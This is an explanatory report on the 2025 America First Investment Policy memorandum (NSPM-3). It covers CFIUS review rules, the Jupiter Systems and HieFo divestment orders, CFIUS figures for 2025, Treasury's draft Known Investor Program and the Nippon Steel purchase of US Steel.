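# The America First Investment Policy Memorandum of February 2025 (NSPM-3)

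## What the memorandum orders and what legal force it has

The America First Investment Policy is a national security presidential memorandum (NSPM-3) that President Donald Trump signed on 21 February 2025. It sets policy on foreign investment in American companies and land, and on American investment in China. Trump wanted to attract more capital from allied countries, some of which have very large sovereign wealth funds. He also wanted to cut investment ties with China by keeping Chinese buyers out of sensitive American businesses and American money out of companies that help the Chinese military.

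The official text, the White House's *America First Investment Policy* (2025), justifies the second aim by citing China's strategy of "Military-Civil Fusion", under which Beijing compels civilian companies and research institutions to support its armed forces and intelligence services. Most of the orders on foreign investment depend on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS).

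### How CFIUS reviews a deal

President Gerald Ford set up CFIUS by executive order in 1975. The Secretary of the Treasury chairs it. According to CFIUS's *Committee Composition*, the other members are the heads of the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative's office and the White House science office. The Secretary of Agriculture joins for deals involving farmland or the farm industry, and the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Labor are nonvoting members. CFIUS considers only national security. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the committee has reviewed just a small subset of foreign investment.

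CFIUS gets its powers from section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. It can review any merger, acquisition or takeover that could give a foreign person control of a US business, whatever the industry. It can review a non-controlling stake if the business handles critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data, and if the investor gets a board or observer seat, non-public technical information or a say in important decisions. It can also review foreign purchases and leases of real estate at ports or near military bases and other sensitive government sites.

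In a greenfield investment, a foreign company builds a new factory instead of buying an existing firm. Some greenfield projects fall outside CFIUS's jurisdiction because there is no US business to take over, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *President Trump issues “America First Investment Policy”*.

Filing is mostly voluntary. The regulation in eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* requires it, with some exceptions, in two situations. The first is when a foreign government has a substantial interest in an investor, and that investor acquires a substantial interest in one of the sensitive businesses just described. The second is when the American business works on a critical technology that it would need US authorisation to export to the investor. The parties must then file at least 30 days before completing the deal. CFIUS can also review a deal that nobody reported, even after it is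 completed.

Parties can file a short form, called a declaration, or a long form, called a notice. A declaration generally runs to no more than five pages and has no filing fee. CFIUS has 30 days to assess it and can then clear the deal, ask for a notice, tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion, or start a review itself. A notice may carry a fee and leads to a review of up to 45 days. CFIUS can add an investigation of up to 45 more days, and another 15 in extraordinary circumstances.

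Very few deals ended in a formal refusal before the memorandum. According to CFIUS's *Filing Guidance*, from 2022 to 2024 the committee cleared 95 percent of notices, 82 percent without conditions and 13 percent with them, and referred 0.3 percent to the President. In another 5 percent, the parties withdrew their notice and abandoned the deal, so the referral figure understates how many deals failed.

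In this three-part test, CFIUS defines threat as the foreign person's intent and capability to harm national security, vulnerability as how open the American business is to such harm, and consequence as the damage that could reasonably follow if someone exploited the vulnerability. If a foreign person were buying a company that designs sensors with military uses, for example, CFIUS would ask whether the buyer is likely and able to pass the know-how on, how sensitive the know-how is, and what a hostile government could do with it.

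If CFIUS finds a risk that other laws do not adequately cover, it can negotiate or impose a mitigation agreement, a binding set of conditions. CFIUS staff have published sample conditions, including separate storage for protected technology, limits on who may enter a site, periodic reviews of source code, and outside monitors. If no conditions would resolve the risk, CFIUS can refer the deal to the President, who must announce a decision within 15 days and may block the deal or order the buyer to sell. Before doing either, the President must find credible evidence that the buyer might threaten national security. The President must also find that other laws offer no adequate protection, leaving aside the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions. Courts cannot review either finding.

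Clearance also gives the parties a safe harbour. Neither CFIUS nor the President will normally reopen a cleared deal unless someone made a material misstatement or materially violated a mitigation agreement, according to CFIUS's annual report for 2025. This protection is the main reason to file when the law does not require it.

Outbound screening applies to American investment in foreign companies. The US programme, in force since 2 January 2025, bans some investments in Chinese-linked companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI, and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others.

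### The directives in section 2

Section 2(a) of the memorandum makes a general commitment to an open investment environment. Section 2(b) qualifies it for sensitive American businesses, such as those that handle critical technology, vital infrastructure or personal data. The government will loosen its limits on foreign investors in these businesses "in proportion to their verifiable distance and independence" from the predatory practices of China and other foreign adversaries or threat actors. Section 4 lists the foreign adversaries: China with Hong Kong and Macau, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and the regime of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. An investor's ties therefore matter as well as its nationality, and a fund from a friendly country could get worse treatment if it has a Chinese partner. Hogan Lovells read the wording as pressure on companies to scrutinise such relationships and in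 some cases to end them.

Paragraph (c) promises a "fast-track" process for investors from "specified allied and partner sources", but does not name any allied country. The process is to be based on objective standards and carry security conditions, including that investors avoid partnering with foreign adversaries. Treasury responded with the Known Investor Program. Paragraph (d) promises faster environmental reviews for any investment in the United States above $1 billion and does not require that the money come from abroad.

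The restrictions begin in paragraph (e), which commits the government to new rules. These are to stop Americans from investing in industries that advance Military-Civil Fusion, and to stop "PRC-affiliated persons" from buying critical American businesses and assets, with an exception for investments that serve American interests. The memorandum does not define a PRC-affiliated person, so it is unclear how much Chinese ownership or influence would count.

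Paragraph (f) is the longest on inbound money. The government will use "all necessary legal instruments", CFIUS among them, to restrict Chinese-affiliated investment in American technology, critical infrastructure, health care, agriculture, energy, raw materials and other strategic sectors. It will protect farmland and real estate near sensitive facilities. It will also seek, in part through consultation with Congress, to do the following:

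- strengthen CFIUS's authority over greenfield investments;
- restrict foreign adversaries' access to American talent and operations in sensitive technologies, AI above all;
- widen the range of "emerging and foundational" technologies that CFIUS can address.

The first part uses the word "restrict", and the memorandum does not close any of these sectors outright. But the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *President Trump Announces America First Investment Policy* (2025) warned that the instruction could amount to a complete prohibition in some industries, depending on how CFIUS applies it.

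Under paragraph (g), the administration will stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements, and conditions should generally be concrete actions that a company can finish within a specific time. Previously, most conditions applied in perpetuity unless CFIUS ended them. The drafting is awkward because only the first provision is limited to investments from foreign adversary countries. Crowell & Moring read the paragraph as relief for allied investors. It could hurt a Chinese buyer, because if a risk needs permanent supervision and CFIUS no longer offers it, a refusal is more likely.

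Under paragraph (h), the United States continues to welcome passive investment from all foreign persons, including Chinese ones. Passive investment means a non-controlling stake with no voting, board or other governance rights, no managerial influence or part in substantive decisions, and no non-public access to technology, technical information, products or services. The paragraph changes little because CFIUS already leaves most such stakes alone, but it narrows paragraph (f).

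Paragraph (i) commits the government to further deter American investment in China's military-industrial sector, possibly by imposing IEEPA sanctions that freeze assets or by using existing orders on Chinese military companies' securities and on outbound investment. Under paragraph (j), the administration will only "consider" new or wider limits on American investment in Chinese semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, biotechnology, hypersonics, aerospace, advanced manufacturing, directed energy and other areas tied to Military-Civil Fusion. It will also consider covering private equity, venture capital, greenfield projects, corporate expansions and publicly traded securities, including investments by pension funds and university endowments. Paragraph (j) does not itself extend the rules, although the administration had already promised new ones in paragraph (e).

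The remaining paragraphs deal with tax and the stock market. In (k) the administration undertakes to review whether to suspend or terminate the 1984 income tax treaty with China. Under (l) it will do three things to protect American savers:

- determine whether companies covered by the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act meet adequate auditing standards;
- review allegations of fraud and the structures through which foreign-adversary companies trade on US exchanges, including the "variable interest entity", in which shareholders own a company that has contracts with the Chinese business instead of owning the business itself;
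- restore the "highest fiduciary standards" for pension plans, with the aim of making foreign-adversary companies ineligible for pension money.

### Who must carry it out

Section 3 divides the work as follows.

| Part of section 2 | Official responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| (a) to (k) | Secretary of the Treasury, in consultation with State, Defense, Commerce and the Trade Representative, and in coordination with CFIUS members on its powers | Take action, including new regulations, under IEEPA, section 721 and other statutes |
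| (d) | Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency, in consultation with other agencies | Carry out the faster environmental reviews |
| (l), audits | Secretary of the Treasury | Engage "as appropriate" with the Securities and Exchange Commission and the audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board |
| (l), company structures and fraud | Attorney General, in coordination with the FBI Director | Give a written recommendation on the risk to investors from all foreign-adversary companies listed in the United States |
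| (l), pensions | Secretary of Labor | Publish updated fiduciary standards for investments in those companies' public securities |

The memorandum assigns nearly all of its tasks to Treasury and gives it wide discretion over how to carry them out. Only the Attorney General and the Secretary of Labor have to produce a particular document.

### What the memorandum can change by itself

A presidential memorandum instructs the President's own officials and does not amend statutes or regulations. Section 3 limits implementation to what the law and available appropriations permit, and under section 5 the memorandum creates no right enforceable against the government. The signing therefore did not change the written rules for a Chinese company bidding for an American one. In *America First Investment Policy*, a client alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, Friedman, McAllister and colleagues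 (2025) wrote that the memorandum imposed no immediate rights or obligations on companies, though they expected wide-ranging changes to follow.

The memorandum could, however, affect how CFIUS weighs a case. Section 721 lists factors for the committee to consider, ending with any other factor that the President or the committee thinks appropriate. CFIUS now names the memorandum among the presidential documents that elaborate on and expand that list. Officials can therefore give a Chinese connection more weight without writing a new rule.

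The 2018 law that last overhauled CFIUS does not single out any country, as CFIUS tells investors, and the committee must support each condition or referral with a risk analysis of the particular transaction. The government could therefore use section 721 to keep Chinese buyers out of a whole sector only by blocking their deals one at a time. A blanket ban would have to rest on another law.

Treasury can do a good deal more under section 721 as it stands, although changes to the regulations require public notice and comment. The periods for reviewing deals are maximums, so a fast track needs no legislation. Simpler mitigation is also possible, but the U.S. Code bars CFIUS from accepting an agreement that does not resolve the security concern, and a short list of one-off tasks will not always do that. Treasury can adjust what counts as close to a military base, but it cannot add new categories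 of real estate, so a purchase of bare farmland far from any sensitive site stays outside CFIUS's jurisdiction unless Congress acts.

The greenfield directive faces the same difficulty, since section 721 is mostly about existing businesses. Friedman and colleagues thought that extending CFIUS to more greenfield investments, or to more technologies, would likely require Congress. Their claim about greenfield investments is well supported. The claim about technologies is less clear, because the statute already counts as critical any emerging or foundational technology that the government controls under a separate export-control law, and it lets the Treasury Secretary recommend additions. New controls under that law would widen CFIUS's reach without an amendment to section 721. Lawmakers have taken an interest in the greenfield gap, partly, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026),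 because of high-profile Chinese projects in the United States.

The President needed Congress least on outbound investment. President Biden had created the outbound investment programme by executive order under IEEPA, which gives presidents broad power over foreign transactions once they declare a national emergency. Friedman and colleagues concluded that Trump could expand the programme in the same way. Congress gave it its own statute, the COINS Act, only in December 2025.

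The memorandum sets no deadlines, even for the Attorney General's recommendation or the new pension standards. *President Trump Issues America First Investment Policy Memorandum* (Varma, 2025) contrasts it with the trade memorandum Trump signed a month earlier, which required a series of reports by 1 April 2025.

One of those reports concerned outbound investment. In the memorandum of 20 January, *America First Trade Policy* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told the Treasury Secretary to examine whether to modify or replace Biden's order and whether the new outbound rule had sufficient controls. The February memorandum refers to this review as still under way and adds the sectors and types of investment for it to consider. Treasury therefore had a deadline for its recommendations on the outbound programme, but none for acting on them.

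## Tighter review of Chinese investment

In the year after he signed the memorandum, Trump ordered two companies under Chinese control to give up American technology businesses. One business supplied the military with equipment for its command centres, and the other made chips. Both purchases were small and had closed months or years before CFIUS reviewed them.

### The order to sell Jupiter Systems

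Jupiter Systems, a California company with about 30 employees, makes processors that display many video feeds at once on a wall of screens. It has sold these processors to every branch of the US military and to a government laboratory that does nuclear research, according to an investigation by The Wire China. In February 2020 Suirui, a videoconferencing company in Beijing, bought Jupiter for $7.5 million. Neither company told CFIUS. A person familiar with the matter told The Wire China that Suirui thought the deal was too small to be worth reporting and that compliance might cost too much.

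CFIUS found out in 2024 and asked for a filing, which the companies submitted that October. According to the Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2026), the committee concluded in December that compromised Jupiter products could let outsiders access data in military and critical infrastructure systems or disable those systems. Another concern was that China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that the Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company, held 8.9 percent of Suirui and could appoint a director.

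CFIUS first offered mitigation terms under which Suirui would become a passive owner with restricted access to Jupiter's products, data and systems. Jupiter would have American citizens as its top executives, undergo independent cybersecurity audits and publicly disclose its foreign ownership. The companies rejected these terms and stopped dealing with the committee in January 2025. Treasury opened a formal review on 7 April, about six weeks after the memorandum. CFIUS would now accept only an end to Suirui's ownership, which Suirui also refused.

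Trump signed the order *Regarding the Acquisition of Jupiter Systems, LLC by Suirui International Co., Limited* (Federal Register, 2025) on 8 July 2025. It prohibited the purchase five years after it took place and gave Suirui 120 days to sell Jupiter, along with its intellectual property and source code. Suirui immediately lost access to Jupiter's non-public code, technical information, computer systems and American premises. The two companies had to certify every week that they were complying. Suirui also had to name any buyer to CFIUS, which then had 30 days to object. The order contains little reasoning beyond the two findings that section 721 requires, and it does not mention the memorandum.

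CFIUS extended the deadline twice, to 3 February 2026, and Suirui missed it. Jupiter had held unsuccessful talks with at least three companies from the United Arab Emirates. According to court filings, Suirui also turned down an offer of less than $10.5 million from an American firm, NanoLumens, though the head of NanoLumens told The Wire China that the talks were only exploratory. A Jupiter manager testified that Suirui did not think Beijing would approve a sale to an American company. Suirui's chief executive told CFIUS by email that he reported every meeting to the Chinese authorities. A Chinese owner ordered to sell may therefore need the consent of two governments that want different buyers.

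On 9 February 2026 the Department of Justice filed its first lawsuit to enforce a presidential order under section 721. It asked the federal district court in Washington to put Jupiter under a receiver, an outside manager who answers to the court, while the case continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) describes the main legal dispute. Suirui and Jupiter argued that CFIUS had denied them due process by giving them only a summary of its unclassified evidence. The government replied that only the appeals court could hear that argument.

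On 26 May 2026, the court ruled that companies can raise a due process defence in such a case, but that CFIUS's letters had given these companies enough information to respond. It then appointed the receiver. The law firm Freshfields notes in *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026) that the court saw the risk as coming from Suirui's control of Jupiter, not from any proven misconduct. A clean record would therefore do little to help another Chinese owner in the same position.

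The ruling was preliminary, and Suirui appealed. By early July, a year after the order, Suirui had lost control of Jupiter but still owned it. The receiver had warned that Jupiter would run out of cash by mid-July. "When anything is the first, it's usually not going to be the quickest," Loyaan Egal, a partner at another law firm, said of the case in Morgan Lewis' *Jupiter's Descent* (2026).

### The order on EMCORE's chip business

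On 2 January 2026 Trump ordered HieFo Corporation to give up chip and wafer assets, including a factory, that it had bought from the New Jersey company EMCORE. HieFo had paid $2.92 million for them in April 2024, and CFIUS reviewed the purchase afterwards, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *President Trump Issues Order Requiring HieFo Corporation to Divest Ownership* (2026).

HieFo is an American company registered in Delaware. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders HieFo Corporation to Divest EMCORE Corporation Chip and Wafer* (2026) explains that it counts as a foreign person because, according to the order, a Chinese citizen controls it. The memorandum does not define "PRC-affiliated persons", but the government did not need that term here because section 721 already covers an American company under foreign control.

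MLex's *Trump blocks Emcore's chip deal with HieFo, citing national security concerns* (2026) quotes Treasury's two reasons: HieFo could gain access to EMCORE's intellectual property and know-how, and it could divert the supply of indium phosphide chips away from the United States. Indium phosphide is a semiconductor used in lasers for fibre-optic networks. Digital Watch's *Trump orders China-linked chip deal unwound* (2026) reports that HieFo had 180 days to sell, with a deadline at the start of July 2026.

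It is hard to attribute either order to the memorandum, because the Jupiter investigation began under President Biden and both orders rest on powers that presidents already had. The orders fit the memorandum's instruction to use those powers against Chinese-affiliated investment in technology, and they show that even a low-priced deal can be subject to such an order.

### Farmland and technical expertise

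On the day Trump signed the Jupiter order, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins signed a memorandum of understanding confirming the Department of Agriculture's (USDA's) role in CFIUS reviews that involve agriculture. It also commits the two departments to share more information on foreign investment in farmland. USDA has such information because a 1978 law requires foreign owners of farmland to report their holdings to it.

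The agreement changes little in law. In 2024, Congress had already given the Secretary of Agriculture a seat on CFIUS for farm cases, and the agreement does not extend the committee's jurisdiction to land it could not review before. Few farm deals reach CFIUS. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025, published on 7 August 2026, lists one declaration and no notices for crop production. Parties filed another 14 cases under the separate real estate rules, which cover all kinds of land.

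The Congressional Research Service notes that the Congress elected in 2024 amended section 721 on CFIUS's power to identify the government facilities near which it can review foreign land purchases. The amendment could matter more for farmland than the agreement between the departments, since farmland comes under review mainly because it is near such a facility.

Treasury also set up an Office of Research and Analysis in 2025, where scientists, engineers and data specialists investigate foreign investments. The memorandum did not ask for this office, but CFIUS needs such expertise to judge how sensitive a technology is or whether a proposed safeguard would work. Until now the committee has relied heavily on its member agencies for technical advice, and those agencies had considerable staff shortages in 2025.

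### Greenfield projects and emerging technologies

The memorandum also calls for stronger authority over greenfield investments. CFIUS can review a Chinese manufacturer's purchase of a battery factory in Ohio because the manufacturer would take control of an American business. If the manufacturer instead bought an empty field and built the same factory there, CFIUS could review only the land purchase, and only if the field were close enough to a sensitive site.

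Greenfield projects were still not a separate category when the Congressional Research Service listed CFIUS's powers at the end of May 2026. The amendment on government facilities can help in some cases, because each site that CFIUS adds to its list brings the surrounding land under review, including land where a foreign company wants to build. It does not let the committee review a plant in an industrial park far from any listed site, whatever the plant makes.

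CFIUS's list of "emerging and foundational" technologies still depends on export controls. The annual report must describe any technologies the Treasury Secretary recommends for such controls. The public version for 2025 describes none, although Congress also receives a classified version.

A longer list would probably affect few Chinese filings at first. In 2025, CFIUS handled 166 filings involving American critical technology companies. Eight were from Chinese investors and 20 were from Japanese investors. Some Chinese buyers may expect a refusal and never file, so the number of filings may understate Chinese interest.

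### The CFIUS figures for 2025

The annual report is the best available evidence of whether review has tightened in practice. The table compares its figures with those for the year before. Some of the 2024 figures come from analyses by two law firms, Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) and Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All filings | 325 | 347 |
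| Declarations | 116 | 140 |
| Notices | 209 | 207 |
| Notices from Chinese investors, refilings included | 26 | 33 |
| Notices with any mitigation measure | 25 | 25 |
| Notices cleared with a mitigation agreement | 16 | 15 |
| Unreported deals that CFIUS investigated | 98 | 90 |
| Unreported deals for which it requested a filing | 12 | 9 |
| Site visits to check compliance | 79 | 40 |
| Presidential decisions | 2 | 2 |

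Chinese investors submitted 33 notices, more than investors from any other country, but some of these covered the same deal. When the parties and CFIUS cannot agree before the deadline, the parties often withdraw their notice and refile it, which restarts the review period and counts as another notice. Parties withdrew 61 notices in 2025 and refiled 51 of them, mostly after CFIUS had told them that their deal posed a risk. Investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada had the most deals when each deal is counted once. Since Canadian investors filed only 15 notices, the Chinese notices probably represent about 15 deals at most. The increase from 26 to 33 Chinese notices may therefore reflect longer negotiations rather than more Chinese investment.

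The rise in total filings has little to do with China. It came entirely from declarations, and Chinese investors submitted only five of those.

Government shutdowns complicate the comparison. CFIUS's deadlines stop running when funding lapses, and CFIUS says the pauses totalled more than 120 days. Only 43 of those days fell in 2025, between 1 October and 12 November. The rest came from two lapses between January and April 2026, which delayed decisions on some notices from late 2025. The autumn shutdown also delayed the acceptance of new cases, so the total of 347 may understate how many deals parties wanted to file, and the drop of two notices is not meaningful.

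The shutdowns matter more for waiting times. CFIUS leaves paused days out of its averages, so the parties to a case that went to investigation may have waited much longer than the reported 83 days. A company with a case open throughout the autumn shutdown lost six weeks that the figures don't include.

Enforcement looks looser, if anything, and Wiley describes it as a "less strident enforcement posture". CFIUS investigated slightly fewer unreported deals, which could be due to the shutdown. Site visits fell by half, too large a drop for the shutdown to explain, since it took up only about an eighth of the year. CFIUS disclosed no civil penalties, after announcing a substantial number of enforcement actions in 2024, but it did issue two formal findings that parties had failed to make a mandatory filing.

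The two presidential decisions for 2025 are the Jupiter and HieFo orders, since CFIUS counts the HieFo order by the year of its review. There were two for 2024 and none for 2021 through 2023. Presidents have used the power more often recently, but the increase began before the memorandum.

### Mitigation after the memorandum

CFIUS cleared about 7 percent of notices with a mitigation agreement in 2025, compared with 14 percent in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023. Dechert calls this trend consistent with the memorandum's aim of moving away from mitigation. But most of the decline came before the memorandum, as the share had already dropped to 8 percent in 2024, under Biden, and Dechert points out that the data do not establish a cause.

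The broader count was 25 notices in both years. The 2025 figure includes the 15 agreements in cleared cases, but also temporary restrictions during a review and conditions on parties that were abandoning their deals. The narrower count therefore better shows how often CFIUS accepts supervision in return for approval. It fell by one case in the memorandum's first year.

The content of the agreements fits less well with the memorandum's preference for tasks that a company can finish. CFIUS's examples of measures from 2025 include outside monitors, annual reports, independent audits, government-approved security officers and limits on communication between the American business and its foreign owner. These measures last as long as the agreement does. Another example, a guarantee of supply to the government, lasts only for a defined period. CFIUS does not break the measures down by country, so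 it may have stopped offering the open-ended ones to Chinese investors while keeping them for allied investors.

CFIUS ended 23 agreements in 2025 and was still monitoring 234 at the end of the year. It signed 18 new ones: 15 for cleared deals, two with parties that abandoned their purchases, and one from a second review of a deal that a president had prohibited. At 23 a year, ending all 234 would take about ten years, even if CFIUS signed no new ones.

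Without open-ended agreements, a Chinese buyer could face easier terms or a refusal, depending on the risk. If the concern is a single warehouse beside a naval base, or one product line with military customers, the buyer can sell it and own the rest without years of audits. Dechert suggests watching whether CFIUS asks investors from foreign adversary countries for more finite or structural remedies, such as the sale of a unit.

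In other cases, such as Jupiter, the buyer's control is itself the problem, and the only step the buyer can complete is to sell. Before the memorandum, CFIUS was willing to let Suirui keep the company under permanent supervision, but afterwards it was not. The new policy may have made refusal more likely, but Suirui's conduct is a simpler explanation. Suirui had rejected the supervision, answered questions late and stopped talking to CFIUS, and the committee might well have refused even without a new policy.

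In 2025, parties abandoned ten deals after filing a notice with CFIUS, about 5 percent of notices and the same share as in 2022 to 2024. They abandoned three for commercial reasons and seven because CFIUS saw no adequate safeguard or the parties would not accept its terms. CFIUS does not say how many of the ten involved Chinese buyers, and nobody can count the buyers the memorandum deterred from bidding. Still, refusal seems more likely than approval for a Chinese company seeking control of a sensitive business because, as Freshfields observes, the committee generally has little difficulty making the case that a Chinese investor is a threat.

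## The fast track for investors from allied countries

Treasury is building the Known Investor Program to deliver the fast track that the memorandum promised investors from allied countries. Frequent investors would give CFIUS information about themselves before they file a deal, so the committee has less to find out during the review.

### From directive to pilot

In April 2025 Deputy Treasury Secretary Michael Faulkender said the department was considering a knowledge base to simplify collecting information from repeat filers. Treasury announced the fast-track programme and an online portal for it on 8 May, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Treasury Announces First Steps Toward Fast Track CFIUS Process*.

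A pilot began later that year. Treasury picked a small number of frequent filers from different countries and keeps their names confidential. The investors answered a long questionnaire and suggested ways to make reviews more efficient.

In February 2026 the Treasury Department published its draft criteria in *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), with comments due by 18 March. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, expected the final details before the end of the year. But in early September Chris Pilkerton, the Assistant Secretary in charge of investment security, said he expected the programme to start in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*). Treasury had announced no earlier date by the start of December. A 2027 start would come at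 least 22 months after Trump ordered the fast track.

### Who would qualify

An investor would have to pass all of these draft tests, and so would any affiliate it wants to include.

| Subject | Draft requirement |
|---|---|
| Filing history | At least three separate deals submitted to CFIUS in the past three years, and at least one more expected within 12 months |
| Record with CFIUS | In the past five years, no written notice from CFIUS of a material misstatement or omission, a false certification or a material breach of a mitigation agreement, condition or order |
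| US government lists | Neither the investor nor its parent is on any of six lists of sanctioned, export-restricted or Chinese military companies |
| Location | No headquarters in a foreign adversary country, no more than half of employees there, and not all factories or all research sites there |
| Ownership by adversary governments or listed parties | No more than 10 percent, and no right to appoint a director |
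| Ownership by other companies or citizens of adversary countries | No more than 25 percent |
| Directors and officers | None who are citizens of an adversary country or mainly located in one |
| Suppliers | To the investor's knowledge, no components, equipment or infrastructure from companies on three of the lists |

The draft's filing test requires an investor to have submitted three deals to CFIUS. CFIUS must have cleared at least one of them, or told the parties that it could not reach a conclusion on the basis of a declaration. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* describes a stricter test, in which all three deals must have been cleared. The draft's test still excludes any investor new to the United States, even one from a friendly country.

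The memorandum referred to "specified" allied and partner sources, but the draft does not name any. It excludes investors with close ties to adversaries and leaves the programme open to everyone else, so a frequent investor from a neutral country could qualify.

Some limits on Chinese ties are loose and others are very strict. A company with nine of its ten laboratories in China would pass the research test, but one senior vice president living in Shanghai would disqualify it. The supplier test has no minimum amount, so as the draft is worded, an investor would fail if it knowingly used a single router from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company on one of the lists. Treasury asked whether any of the criteria were too narrow and may relax the supplier test.

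### How a deal would go through the programme

Suppose an allied government's sovereign wealth fund wants to buy 30 percent of an American company whose AI model analyzes hospital scans. The company holds the records of millions of patients, and the fund would get a seat on its board. The fund must file with CFIUS because a state-owned investor is acquiring a substantial interest in a business with sensitive personal data.

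CFIUS already has much of what it needs to know about investors in the programme. The draft questionnaire asks for everyone who holds more than 5 percent of the investor, biographies of its directors and officers, its voting rules and its usual investment partners. It also asks how often the investor has used veto rights over companies it part-owns, and what it plans to invest in adversary countries over the next two years.

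The fund would still have to describe the American business and the structure of the deal when it files, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *CFIUS Known Investor Frequently Asked Questions*. CFIUS would want to know what the board seat allows the fund to do and whether anyone at the fund could see patient records.

The information investors supply in advance mostly concerns threat, the part of the CFIUS risk test about the buyer, so CFIUS could assess that part faster. Vulnerability and consequence depend on the target, so CFIUS has to assess them afresh for each deal. If the same fund later bid for a company whose AI model finds military targets in satellite images, its owners and directors might be unchanged, but a leak could do far more damage. CFIUS might also need to reassess the threat, since one of the fund's partners may be uninterested in hospital scans but very interested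 in satellite images.

It is not clear how much time the fund would save. The programme does not change the legal time limits, so CFIUS could still use the full review and investigation periods. Treasury has not decided what participants will get in return for their answers, and in February it asked the public which "specific process efficiencies or other benefits" it should offer.

### Excepted investors

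Since 2020, CFIUS regulations have given a stronger privilege to "excepted investors" from certain close allies. By 2022 Treasury had named four such countries: Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CFIUS cannot review an excepted investor's non-controlling stakes in sensitive businesses or its purchases of real estate near sensitive sites. Excepted investors are also exempt from mandatory filing, but CFIUS can still review any deal that gives them control of an American business.

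An investor from one of the four countries must also meet conditions on where it is organised and based, who its directors and main owners are, and whether it has broken certain American laws. The Known Investor questionnaire is partly based on that last condition and covers the same kinds of regulatory action.

Excepted status exempts some deals from review, whereas the Known Investor Program is only meant to make reviews more efficient. A Canadian state fund that qualified as an excepted investor could buy the 30 percent stake in the hospital AI company without filing, while a Japanese fund in the Known Investor Program would have to file and wait. But the new programme is open to many more countries. Japan and the United Arab Emirates, for example, were not among the four excepted countries, though they have pledged some of the largest investments in the United States and were among the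 five countries with the most CFIUS filings in 2024.

### Objections to the programme

Many investors welcomed the programme but doubted that it would be worth the paperwork. The questionnaire is longer than the list of information required for an ordinary filing, and investors will probably have to update their answers regularly. An investor that CFIUS has cleared several times may gain little, because the committee already knows it well. Some commenters therefore asked for lower filing fees or a presumption that their future deals carry less risk, according to CSIS. Others worried about privacy because the programme requires so much personal and commercial detail.

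Treasury says participation is voluntary and that CFIUS will not draw a negative conclusion about an investor who stays out. The law keeps investors' answers confidential and exempts them from freedom of information requests. A general presumption of low risk would be harder to grant, because CFIUS must analyse the risk of each transaction.

The doubt about the fast track's benefits is harder to answer. Over the past five years, CFIUS approved about 70 percent of deals within the first 30 or 45 days, so most investors have little time to save. The slower cases often involve a dispute over mitigation, and parties refiled roughly a quarter of the separate deals in 2024. Knowing the investor better might help CFIUS resolve such a dispute, but the mitigation terms also depend on what the American company does. The law firm Pillsbury points out that frequent filers from countries CFIUS considers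 low-risk are the most likely to benefit. They could answer the long questionnaire once and reuse their answers for several deals.

Security hawks worry more about hidden ownership than slow approvals. Swift and Soh (2026) called it the main problem in *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews*, a comment for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank. A Chinese buyer can set up an American shell company in minutes without disclosing who owns it, and a buyer who does so will never answer a voluntary programme's questions.

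One of their examples is Canyon Bridge, a fund registered in Delaware that offered $1.3 billion in Chinese state money for the American chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor in 2016. The parties filed with CFIUS and Trump blocked the deal, which weakens the example. A better one is the Chinese group Fosun's 2015 purchase of Wright USA, which insured CIA and FBI officials. CFIUS examined that deal only after Fosun had gained access to the insurer's records.

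Swift and Soh want the government to collect ownership information from far more American companies. They would also bar investors from countries that the Commerce Department classes as non-market economies or that help adversaries evade sanctions. These measures would make the programme harder to abuse, but they would also shut out some independent investors because of their governments' conduct. The memorandum proposed instead to judge investors by their own distance from adversaries.

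The point about shell companies is correct, but it mainly supports taking other measures as well. A hidden Chinese owner who stays out of the fast track gains nothing from it, and Swift and Soh accept that quicker work on safe investors could free staff for risky ones. A greater danger is that a dishonest investor joins. Investors would assess their own eligibility and certify the results, and CFIUS does not plan to advise them on whether they qualify. Some of the other comments asked for detailed verification and an analysis of each applicant's business network, which would address this danger but create more work for everyone.

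CSIS concluded that it was too early to judge whether the programme works, and it still is. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (September 2026) called its practical benefits uncertain. The pilot's participants are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether their deals went through faster.

### Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel

The largest test so far of how the administration treats an allied buyer took place outside the programme. In December 2023 the Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed to buy US Steel for $14.9 billion. The United Steelworkers union opposed the deal, and both Biden and Trump promised during the election campaign to block it (Fortune, 2025). CFIUS members could not agree on a recommendation, and Biden prohibited the purchase on 3 January 2025.

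Trump ordered a new review in April and changed the outcome on 13 June. The White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* keeps the purchase prohibited unless the companies sign a security agreement with the government and continue to comply with it. They completed the deal on 18 June.

Hunton's *Nippon Steel Completes Acquisition of US Steel Under National Security Agreement* sets out the published terms. Nippon Steel must invest about $11 billion in US Steel by 2028. US Steel must keep its headquarters in Pittsburgh, have American citizens as its top managers and most of its directors, and maintain enough capacity in the United States to meet demand there. It also had to issue the government a golden share, which lets the government appoint one independent director and lets the President veto certain decisions, including a move abroad,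 some plant closures and cuts to the promised investment.

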